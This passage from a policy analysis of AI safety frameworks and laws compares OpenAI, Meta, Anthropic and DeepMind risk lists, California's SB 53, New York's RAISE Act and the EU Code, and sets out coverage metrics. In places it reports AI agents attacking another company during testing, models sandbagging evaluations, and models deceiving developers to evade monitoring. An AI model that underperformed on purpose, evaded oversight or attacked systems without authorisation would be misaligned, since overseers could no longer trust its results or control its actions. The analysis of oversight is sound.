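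Meta's requirement that testers be able to simulate a scenario serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable. The two lists differ more on novelty. OpenAI compares a model with what people could do without frontier AI, while Meta compared it with the tools that existed at the time. Under Meta's wording, a danger could stop being "net new" because other companies' models had already made it common.

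OpenAI's list still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It applied the framework's cybersecurity threshold to its Astra model in September and had apparently not published a replacement by early December.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its 2025 text, adds loss of control to the two original risk areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It also replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", so a model can now reach a threshold even if other tools would also help an attacker. Measurement is now an explicit condition, as Meta sets some potentially catastrophic outcomes aside for more research "before they can be rigorously measured". The other 2025 criteria may no longer be current, and can be checked against the new framework's section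 on outcomes and thresholds.

Meta's addition of loss of control also shows how much its earlier list of risks depended on a forecast. In 2025 Meta said it was focusing on the most urgent outcomes rather than on theoretical risks that "may not plausibly be presented by the technology we are actually building". About a year later it considered loss of control plausible enough to include.

### Six risks tested against OpenAI's criteria

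The table below applies OpenAI's published wording to six risks. OpenAI itself has judged only three of them. It tracks biological weapons and cyberattacks, and it says that persuasion doesn't fit. "Plausible" means only that someone can describe how the harm would happen, and the "severe" column covers how large the harm would be.

| Risk | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
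|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Yes | By proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | In scale and cost | Yes |
| Mass persuasion | Yes | Partly | Usually not, as defined | In scale and cost | Doubtful |
| Biased hiring | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | Partly | Only in the worst cases |
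| Gradual concentration of power | Partly | No | Not as defined | Doubtful | Possibly irremediable |

Help with a biological weapon meets the criteria, although two of the judgments rest on assumptions. Evaluators measure a model's knowledge and infer from it what a novice could do in a laboratory with its help. Calling the risk "net new" also assumes that the same novice could not have succeeded in 2021 with textbooks and a search engine.

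Automated cyberattack meets the novelty criterion only because its wording specifies scale, actor and cost. Criminals were already shutting down hospitals and pipelines before frontier AI existed, but AI could let one person attack many more targets for much less money.

By the same reasoning, mass persuasion would meet the novelty criterion. Propaganda is old, but nobody in 2021 could cheaply hold a separate, tailored conversation with each of ten million voters. OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails. Measurement is part of the difficulty. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as a medium risk after comparing how far AI-written and human-written material changed people's political opinions, but such a test can't show what happens when millions of people read the material and argue about it.

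OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons suggests that it left out persuasion more because of severity than because the risk is hard to study. It moved nuclear risk, which is equally hard to study, to the Research Categories, a second list for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, but it left persuasion off both lists. This is probably because OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, and a manipulated election might not cause enough of any of these to qualify. Leaving persuasion out is therefore mainly a value judgement about what counts as severe, though any expectation that manipulation would lead to mass violence or economic collapse would be a forecast.

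**Biased hiring** is probably the easiest of the six to measure. A tester can send a model thousands of identical job applications under different names and count whom it recommends. But employers discriminated long before 2021, courts can award compensation, and developers can correct a model. Severity depends on how one adds up the losses. If biased tools cost a million applicants $10,000 each in a year, the total would be $10 billion, far below OpenAI's threshold. Over 30 years it would be $300 billion. OpenAI's definition doesn't say whether to add losses across years and employers, so that choice is a value judgement about many small harms. The idea that courts can remedy the harm also relies on a forecast, because applicants seldom learn why a program rejected them.

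Emotional dependence on a chatbot does not qualify as a tracked risk, mainly because it develops slowly and the company can change the product. This assumes that somebody will notice the problem and fix it in time. OpenAI has some ability to notice it. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, which would be more than a million people. The worst outcomes, such as suicide, cannot be remedied, but to qualify, the harm must also reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and it is very hard to establish how many of those a chatbot has caused.

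**Gradual concentration of power** fails the measurability criterion because it depends on contracts, market shares and laws, which nobody can test by examining a model. It may still be the clearest irremediable harm of the six, since people with enough power can prevent others from taking it back. If a government used AI to end free elections without killing anyone, that would also fall outside the definition of severe harm.

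The criteria allow exceptions. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, the ability of a model to speed up AI research, because it says a rapid acceleration could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". A model reaches the Critical threshold if, for instance, it cuts the time needed for a generation of progress to one-fifth of what it was in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. That speed is measurable, but no test connects it to thousands of deaths. The expected harm is that new dangers would appear faster than the company could find and control them.

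There is a good argument for tracking self-improvement early, because a company that waits for a specific harm might no longer be able to respond. A similar argument could be made for persuasion, because a public that can't agree on basic facts will be slow to respond to any other danger. OpenAI accepted an indirect path to harm for self-improvement but not for persuasion. Many people in AI companies already expect AI to build better AI, which makes it easier for them to believe that self-improvement could lead to disaster. That may be why OpenAI treated the two risks differently, though the framework's text can't prove it.

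### Changes between versions

Persuasion was more prominent in the first version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023. It was one of four tracked categories, with a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI also promised dedicated work on "unknown unknowns", new kinds of risk not yet on the list. In the 2025 version, OpenAI describes a general risk assessment and periodic reviews of the categories. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no operational part in its work.

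OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework, but without risk tiers. It attributed this to the "nascency" of the subject, although it had written four levels for persuasion in 2023. It also published tiers for loss of control while describing most of them as exploratory, so an uncertain method doesn't fully explain why manipulation has none.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It set a *critical capability level*, its term for a threshold, for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause harm on a severe scale. The EU's Code of Practice had listed harmful manipulation that July, which may explain the timing. Both companies faced the same measurement problems, so those problems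 alone can't have forced either decision.

In the March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised the risks of highly persuasive AI but called them "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". Collman, Rogero and Brewer quote this passage in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* and point out that Anthropic had by then deleted a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training.

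The March 2025 policy still committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. This changed the required response more than the list of risks.

A company's list of risks can also spread to proposals for legislation. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for developers that focus on four categories of risk, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Developers would test for these risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act. If legislators adopted the proposal as written, the list would be much harder to revise than one in a company policy.

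OpenAI made its latest changes after its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment. Automated monitors must now check training and evaluation runs in which the company's more capable models use tools. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm.

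By November, OpenAI had also introduced reviews before each new stage of development and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These changes apply stronger protection earlier in a model's life against dangers such as cyberattacks and models that act without authorisation. OpenAI has not announced that it will track persuasion, bias or emotional dependence as a result.

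### An outside rating of twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They published a score for each company on each criterion, with quotations and reasons, so that others can check their judgement.

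Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would reach 54 per cent, so the low scores don't simply reflect demands that no AI company could meet. The median fell furthest below the best available practice in governance, where, for example, seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

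Risk identification had the lowest median of the four groups, at 16 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks and relied on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable definition.

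Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. Without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. OpenAI's 2025 framework does better in one respect, because its change log reports the removal of persuasion. But OpenAI explains only that persuasion doesn't "fit the criteria" and doesn't name the criterion, so critics have little to check.

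Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment appears in a document, not whether it is any good or whether staff follow it. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the proposal from which they took their standard. They scored the 2025 texts, which predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and Meta's revision. The percentages rate how well a framework manages risk by the standards of older industries, so Anthropic's 34 per cent is not the share of AI's risks that it covers.

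California law may also discourage companies from promising more. Stelling and colleagues report that the state can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. A company is less likely to violate a framework that lists fewer risks and says "may consider" instead of "will."

### Objections from MIRI researchers and safety engineers

Collman, Rogero and Brewer published their critique in a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but speak only for themselves. They examined five company safety frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025, and concluded that the companies are too confident even about the catastrophes they do track.

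One of Collman and colleagues' methods is to insert words they think a company left out. For example, they change Google DeepMind's reference to models that "pose risks of severe harm" to models that the company *assesses* to pose such risks. A test can miss a dangerous ability, especially if a model deliberately underperforms (*sandbagging*), so a company that treats a reassuring result as proof may apply weaker safeguards than it needs.

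Their larger complaint is that companies list individual risks but never estimate the total. They want each company to estimate the probability of catastrophe, including from causes nobody has thought of, and to say how much risk would make it stop. They give the example of persuasion, which Anthropic's policy left out because the company didn't understand it well enough, even though the same policy called for a compelling case that the threats it hadn't evaluated posed no substantial risk. They think Anthropic could have justified the omission by estimating that the risk was very small, but not by citing a lack of understanding.

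OpenAI's framework uses measurability as a criterion for deciding which risks to track. A strong objection is that a risk doesn't become smaller because nobody can measure it. This objection doesn't depend on the belief that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, so people who worry about elections can make it as well as people who worry about human extinction.

The demand for probabilities is harder to meet. Collman and colleagues cite NASA, which often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. But NASA's engineers have decades of data on how valves and engines fail, and no such record exists for a model far more persuasive than any person. A published guess would at least let outsiders see what a company believes, although it could look more exact than it is.

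OpenAI has since answered part of the criticism about tests. In the 2025 version of its framework, which Collman and colleagues did not cover, OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also says it will prevent a model from deliberately underperforming on tests or assume a cautious upper limit on its abilities. But OpenAI has still not published an estimate of the total risk or a level it would refuse to accept.

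*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds, from a safety engineering perspective, that the safety cases AI researchers have proposed for frontier models concentrate too much on the moment of deployment. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, and the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Engineers begin by identifying hazards, then assess and control them, and keep the argument up to date from design until they take the system out of service. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not just because it flew successfully in tests.

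The stage at which a company looks for hazards affects which ones it finds. Evaluators who examine only a finished model can easily overlook the decision, months earlier, to use a design whose reasoning people can't follow. The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during testing, and OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and test runs in which models used tools. The company already tracked cyberattack as a risk but had not looked for it everywhere it could occur.

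OpenAI's new safety cases and staged reviews address the problem of timing, but they don't by themselves add hazards to the list. A team could write a complete and convincing safety case that a model won't help build weapons or escape its controls, and never mention hiring. Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made.

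### Whether other company rules fill the gaps

The companies answer that safety frameworks were never meant to cover every risk. OpenAI writes that its other safety measures address many harms below the severe level, and Meta says that its wider governance addresses a broader set of risks. These other measures include usage policies, which list what customers may not do, and system cards, which give test results when a model is released. Readers can check the companies' answer against the four conditions for a governable risk.

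OpenAI still addresses persuasion fairly well outside its framework. Through the measures it listed when it removed the category, such as investigations of misuse, the company names the risk, can detect it and acts on it. But these measures target customers who misuse a model, and don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back.

OpenAI's rules on biased hiring put most of the duty on the employer. The company studies bias in its products, and its usage policies forbid customers from automating important employment decisions without human review. A reviewer may reject an unfair recommendation or simply approve whatever the model suggests. OpenAI has not published a level of measured bias that would stop a release. It could argue that employers should be held responsible because they make the decision and discrimination law already applies to them.

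OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. This risk therefore meets the condition of assessment better than many tracked risks did a few years ago, but again no test result would require the company to act. In October 2026, OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the spec's five core values include human agency and care, and that OpenAI admits current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. A rule about behaviour gives only partial protection if the product doesn't reliably follow it.

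Safeguards are weakest against concentration of power. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have, instructs them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. This might stop a model from helping to plan a coup, but it does little about power that grows through ordinary contracts and purchases, where no single request looks illegitimate. A company also should not be the only judge of whether it has become too powerful.

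Meta describes a broader procedure that could in principle cover any of these risks. Every new launch must go through a review to demonstrate that its risks are "sufficiently mitigated". This connects the review to the decision to release a product, a connection that usage policies and system cards usually lack. But Meta's framework doesn't specify which risks outside its three catastrophic areas reviewers must consider or what result would block a launch, so an outsider can't tell whether evidence of bias in hiring would delay a model's release.

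## Counting which risks the rules cover and which they leave out

A company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it chooses, but several legislatures now require large developers to have one and follow it. Some critics complain that AI law neglects the harms AI does today, and others that it neglects catastrophe. Both complaints are about proportions, so a reader can test them by counting the risks the laws cover, provided the count is based on the legal definitions, because the laws' titles are a poor guide.

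### One definition in three states

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its central term is *catastrophic risk*. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. (An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, set the figure at more than 100 people.) The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

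- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This wording excludes more than it first appears to. If a criminal gang uses a model in a cyberattack and closely directs every step, the gang is providing human oversight, so the attack would qualify only if the model also escaped someone's control. Sixty suicides after long conversations with a chatbot would probably be excluded, because each would count as a separate incident. The definition also leaves out information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, and any lawful activity of the federal government.

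California's law defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law* puts the number of such companies at five to eight. The legislators knew they were leaving out smaller developers, and wrote in the law's findings that these developers' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that California may then need more legislation.

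Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, assesses its models against them and applies safeguards. It must follow that framework, justify any material change within 30 days, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The law therefore relies on developers to help meet the four conditions for a governable risk. Legislators named the risk and made the developer responsible for it, but they let the developer choose the test, the threshold and most of the response. Stelling and colleagues write that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

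The bar for reporting an accident is lower in some respects. A *critical safety incident* includes a loss of control that injures one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer whose agents attacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would have to report the attack only if it injured someone, caused more than $1 billion in damage or involved deception of this kind.

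New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, began with a different definition and covered companies according to how much they spent on computing. An amendment brought both closer to California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is almost word for word the same as California's. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, so a model that caused a stock-market crash but hurt nobody and destroyed nothing would not reach the threshold. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

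Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois went further by making developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028. Under the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signing, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the auditor checks compliance with the Act, so a company could pass every audit without testing for manipulation or bias.

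The three states also differ in how easily officials can propose changes to the definition of catastrophic risk. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, but this requirement doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the responsible agencies can recommend any change to the law in annual reports, which start in 2028 and 2029. None of these recommendations binds the legislature.

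### The European Code's two lists

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to a European commissioner, quotes recital 110 of the Act, which explains the term. The recital's examples range from major accidents and disruption of critical sectors to discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy.

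Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, which has a short list of specific risks and a broad list of risk types. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess the four risks on the short list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the broad types as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. A developer uses these types to identify other systemic risks its model could pose. For each risk it identifies, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards until it is.

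Every developer that signs the Code must therefore assess manipulation, which none of the three American laws mentions. Developers must also consider discrimination, because it falls under fundamental rights, but they have to assess it fully only if they conclude that their model poses a systemic risk of discrimination. Two companies with similar models could reach different conclusions.

The Code is also narrower than the Act. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its chairs and vice-chairs call it voluntary and point out that the safety and security chapter covers only some of the duties for general-purpose models. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of that chapter, applies to models, not to the AI systems that companies build from them. If a recruitment firm uses OpenAI's model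 to build a screening tool that turns out to be biased, the tool falls under a different part of the Act.

### Laws on hiring, intimate images and companion chatbots

That part of the AI Act deals with *high-risk systems*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields it covers. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments took effect on 27 July. The amendments postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

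The same amendments also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Legislators delayed the rules on hiring by 16 months but brought in a ban on another everyday harm within about four. The ban counts against reading the postponement as proof that the EU has lost interest in present harms.

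In the United States, few AI laws address catastrophic risk. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and bills, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. State legislators have also taken up companion chatbots and mental health treatment (ZwillGen, 2025). In 2026 California passed a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. It covers people who already have jobs, so applicants rejected by a program would need other protection.

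China's rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or partners, took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to look for signs of emotional dependence in users and to intervene. OpenAI began testing for this risk voluntarily, and none of the three American frontier laws mentions it.

### From a list of risks to a percentage

The count begins with a *reference list*, which sets out the risks that a complete set of rules might cover. The researcher should choose it before reading the laws, because it is easy to draw up a list of whatever a disliked law omits. For each risk, the researcher then looks for passages that meet the four conditions. *Coverage* is the share of the list that passes:

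coverage = risk categories that meet all four conditions / all risk categories on the list

Every reference list of risks reflects the bias of its source. The AI Incident Database collects reports of past harm, many of them from the press. An engineered pandemic can't appear there until it is too late to prevent it, and an applicant who never learns that a program rejected her won't appear either. The MIT AI Risk Repository combines risks from many published classifications, so it includes dangers that nobody has yet seen, but a risk that is fashionable among researchers may appear under several names. If the list were copied from a company's own safety framework, that framework would appear to cover every risk.

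The level of detail in a list of risks also affects how broad a law looks, though it doesn't change what the law requires of anyone. A list with separate entries for biased hiring, biased lending and biased policing makes a law on catastrophe look narrower than a list with one entry for bias. Splitting weapons into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear would make it look broader.

The scoring needs written rules too. Under SB 53, for example, the developer must assess catastrophic risk but chooses the method, so a lenient scorer and a strict one would disagree on whether the law meets the condition on assessment. Under a ban, the regulator doesn't measure how dangerous a forbidden product is, so it is reasonable to count the check on whether a product falls under the ban as the assessment. As with other kinds of coding, a second person should repeat the scoring, and each score needs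 a quotation to support it.

### Measuring how evenly attention is spread

Coverage treats a risk that gets forty pages the same as one that barely meets the conditions. *Shannon entropy*, a measure from information theory, shows how evenly attention is divided:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of attention each risk receives, and the sum runs over all the risks. Suppose a strategy has 100 paragraphs about four risks. If each risk gets 25 paragraphs, every *p* is 0.25 and log₂ 0.25 is −2, so H = 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits, the maximum for four risks. If one risk gets 70 paragraphs and the others get 10 each, H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × (0.1 × 3.322), or about 1.36 bits. If one risk gets all 100 paragraphs, H is zero.

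H is easier to picture as 2^H, the number of equally covered risks that would give the same H. For the uneven strategy, 2^1.36 is about 2.6, so attention is as concentrated as if it were split equally among two or three risks.

Entropy doesn't show which risk receives the most attention. A strategy with 70 paragraphs on bias and 10 on weapons has the same entropy as one with those numbers reversed. A higher value isn't always better, because a government may have good reasons to focus more on a danger that could kill more people. The maximum also rises with the number of categories, so a researcher can compare two documents only by sorting both with the same list of categories.

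### What 167 papers show about governance

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe a visibility gap, claiming that research and governance divide their attention differently. They found 64 papers by following references from a starting set the team had suggested, and 114 by searching five databases. Eleven appeared in both groups, which left 167. Three researchers grouped keywords from the abstracts into categories, and the whole team refined the result.

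Bias was the most common of the 14 categories, with 72 papers. Unreliable performance and misinformation had about 45 each, environmental effects had 19 and overdependence on AI had 11. Only two papers fell under extreme or catastrophic risks. The counts add up to 348, which includes many papers more than once because they fitted several categories. The shares of this total have an entropy of about 3.40 bits, roughly what ten or eleven equal categories would give. The maximum for 14 categories is 3.81 bits. The research was therefore spread quite evenly, although a few categories had almost no papers.

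Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also recorded whether each harm affected individuals, society or the *biosphere*, meaning ecosystems and the planet as a whole. This adds useful detail to a count of risks, because a court can compensate one applicant whom a biased program rejected while the program goes on excluding a whole group from an industry. The researchers argue that a moderate harm that builds up unnoticed can matter to billions of people, whereas a severe harm to a few individuals may be limited in scope. California's single-incident rule leaves out harms that build up gradually.

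But they did not code any governance documents, and their criticism of the summits relies on general reading and other scholars' work. So there is an entropy figure for research (3.40) but none for governance. To measure the gap, someone would have to sort the summit declarations and the G7 texts into the same 14 categories and compare each category's share with its share in research.

The figure for research also has problems. The database search looked for terms such as "large language model" together with "risk", "harm" or "ethic". A paper about losing control of "advanced AI" could easily use none of the search's terms for the technology. The search also excluded reports from outside academic publishing, where companies and safety organisations put out much of their work on severe risks. Some severe dangers were counted in other categories, with biological misuse under "misuse" and attacks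 by hackers under "cybersecurity". The definition of the extreme category begins with "speculative", so a severe harm would seem to belong elsewhere once it had happened. Finally, the newest papers date from 2023.

Two papers out of 167 is therefore a doubtful estimate of how much researchers cared about catastrophe, even in 2023. The finding that they documented a wide range of other harms is much more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the exact counts. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe the papers as solely an indicator of the range of concerns, but also conclude that the results point to areas needing urgent attention. A count of papers can't establish urgency, because it partly reflects how easy each risk is to study. Researchers can study bias cheaply, quickly and legally by sending prompts to a chatbot, but they can't study a pandemic that way.

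### Eight risks against four sets of rules

The table shows the results of the counting procedure for eight risks, including the six that the previous section tested against OpenAI's criteria. "Yes" means that the rules meet all four conditions on a lenient reading. On this reading, a required assessment counts even if the company chooses the method, and a company's duty to follow its own framework counts as a required action. Illinois has no column because its scores would be the same as New York's.

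| Risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | EU high-risk duties and bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mass manipulation of voters | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Biased hiring | No | No | Partly | From December 2027 |
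| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | No | No | Partly | No |
| AI-generated intimate images | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Gradual concentration of power | No | No | Partly | No |
| **Coverage** | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 1 of 8 (13%), rising to 2 of 8 (25%) |

The Code gets "partly" for four risks because these risks fall under its broad types, but the developer decides whether its model poses them on a systemic scale. If each "partly" counted as half, the Code would score 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent. The high-risk duties partly cover voter manipulation because they will apply to systems intended to influence elections, but not to a general chatbot that a campaign misuses.

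Under a strict reading, both American laws would cover no risks, because legislators did not specify how to test for a risk or when a developer must act. The Code would probably still cover four, since it requires risk scenarios, model evaluations and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable. SB 53 therefore "covers" biological weapons only in the sense that a developer must have a policy on them and follow it, and the law does not itself prevent the release of a model above some level of danger.

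The state columns also show why averaging can mislead. Adding Illinois would give three laws with 38 per cent, but all three use the same definition, so they are not independent evidence that American legislators care mainly about catastrophe.

### The same law on a different list

Suppose a researcher counts only risks that could kill thousands of people or permanently end democratic government: weapons, automated cyberattack, loss of control and concentration of power. SB 53 and the Code each cover three of these four, or 75 per cent, while the EU's high-risk duties and bans cover none. If the researcher dropped concentration of power as too vague to count, SB 53's coverage would rise to 100 per cent. A researcher who believed that mass manipulation could destroy a democracy would add it to the original four, which would lower SB 53's coverage to 60 per cent and raise the Code's to 80.

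The result is very different with the 14 categories from Domínguez Hernández and colleagues. SB 53 clearly covers only one of them, extreme or catastrophic risks, which is 7 per cent of the list. It partly covers two more, misuse and cybersecurity, and counting each as half would raise the total to 14 per cent. A law on severe risks could hardly cover more of this list, because only one category is specifically about severe risks and most of the others are about everyday harms.

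So the coverage of a single law can be 7, 38, 75 or 100 per cent, depending on the list of risks used. Researchers can still use one list to compare two laws, or to follow one law over time, because any differences then come from the texts. The comparison between SB 53 and the Code, for example, is fairly robust because the Code covers at least as much on every version of the eight-risk list. A figure for one law alone is much less informative, and anyone who quotes one should name the list and also give the result on a rival list.

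Weighting the risks still leaves a choice about how to count them. Weighting by the number of research papers would take SB 53's coverage on the list of 14 below 1 per cent, since catastrophe accounts for 2 of the 348 entries. Weighting by expected deaths might take it close to 100 per cent, but the result would depend on an uncheckable estimate of the chance of disaster.

### A gap in one law and a gap in the law as a whole

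When a risk scores low under one law, another law may still govern it. To show that a risk is ungoverned, a researcher has to choose a place and a date and look at everything in force there, including laws that don't mention AI. It would be wrong to add up the four columns above and conclude that six of the eight risks are covered worldwide, because a job applicant in Los Angeles can't rely on a European regulation.

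For a resident of California in January 2027, SB 53 covers three of the eight risks. State and federal discrimination law covers biased hiring. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. These laws bring the total to five of eight. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, partly covers emotional dependence. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but a person can depend heavily on a chatbot without being suicidal. Election law and competition law cover small parts of the other two risks.

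Other California laws therefore cover most of what SB 53 leaves out, and its legislators can fairly say that they wrote one statute among many. But under SB 53 a developer has to assess catastrophic risks before it releases a model, whereas discrimination law mostly works after someone has been harmed and complained, and usually against the employer. A good table would record whether each duty exists, when it applies and who has to carry it out.

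The same distinction applies to the EU's postponement, which delays prevention but leaves the right to sue intact. European employers had to obey discrimination law before the AI Act, and still do. But until December 2027, the Act does not require makers of high-risk hiring tools to manage the tools' risks and check their data before selling them.

One law can also affect how far other rules may go. The duties in New York's RAISE Act add to those under other laws and don't limit anyone's existing rights. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois Act instead overrides local regulation of AI and reserves the subject to the state. Illinois has a separate law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment, but if that law proves too weak, Chicago may not be able to add stricter rules. A table of covered risks wouldn't show this, because the Illinois Act's duties don't concern hiring.

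## Testing whether a framing caused the gap

California's SB 53 doesn't cover biased hiring, and many people who campaign for such laws worry mainly about catastrophe. That doesn't prove that the worry caused the omission. Legislators may have left hiring out because other laws already cover it, because employers objected, or because a bill on one subject is easier to pass. Saying that a framing caused a gap means that the rules would have covered more if people had pictured the future differently, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

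A framing could act at four levels, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Level | What the framing would have to change | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual opinion | How much people worry about each risk | Experiments that randomly assign people to different messages |
| Media attention | Which risks journalists cover and readers look up | Counts of coverage and searches before and after a burst of one framing, allowing for other events |
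| Institutional agendas and money | Which risks get hearings, staff and grants | Agendas and budgets over several years, with records of why somebody dropped a subject |
| Legal text | Which risks a law defines and ties to an action | Successive drafts, with records of who asked for each change and why |

A framing's effect at one level, such as public opinion, may never reach the next, such as legislation. Most voters could worry about misinformation while their legislature passes a law on biological weapons, because few voters follow the drafting of bills.

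### Headlines and individual opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis on individuals in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants included 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to suit the results.

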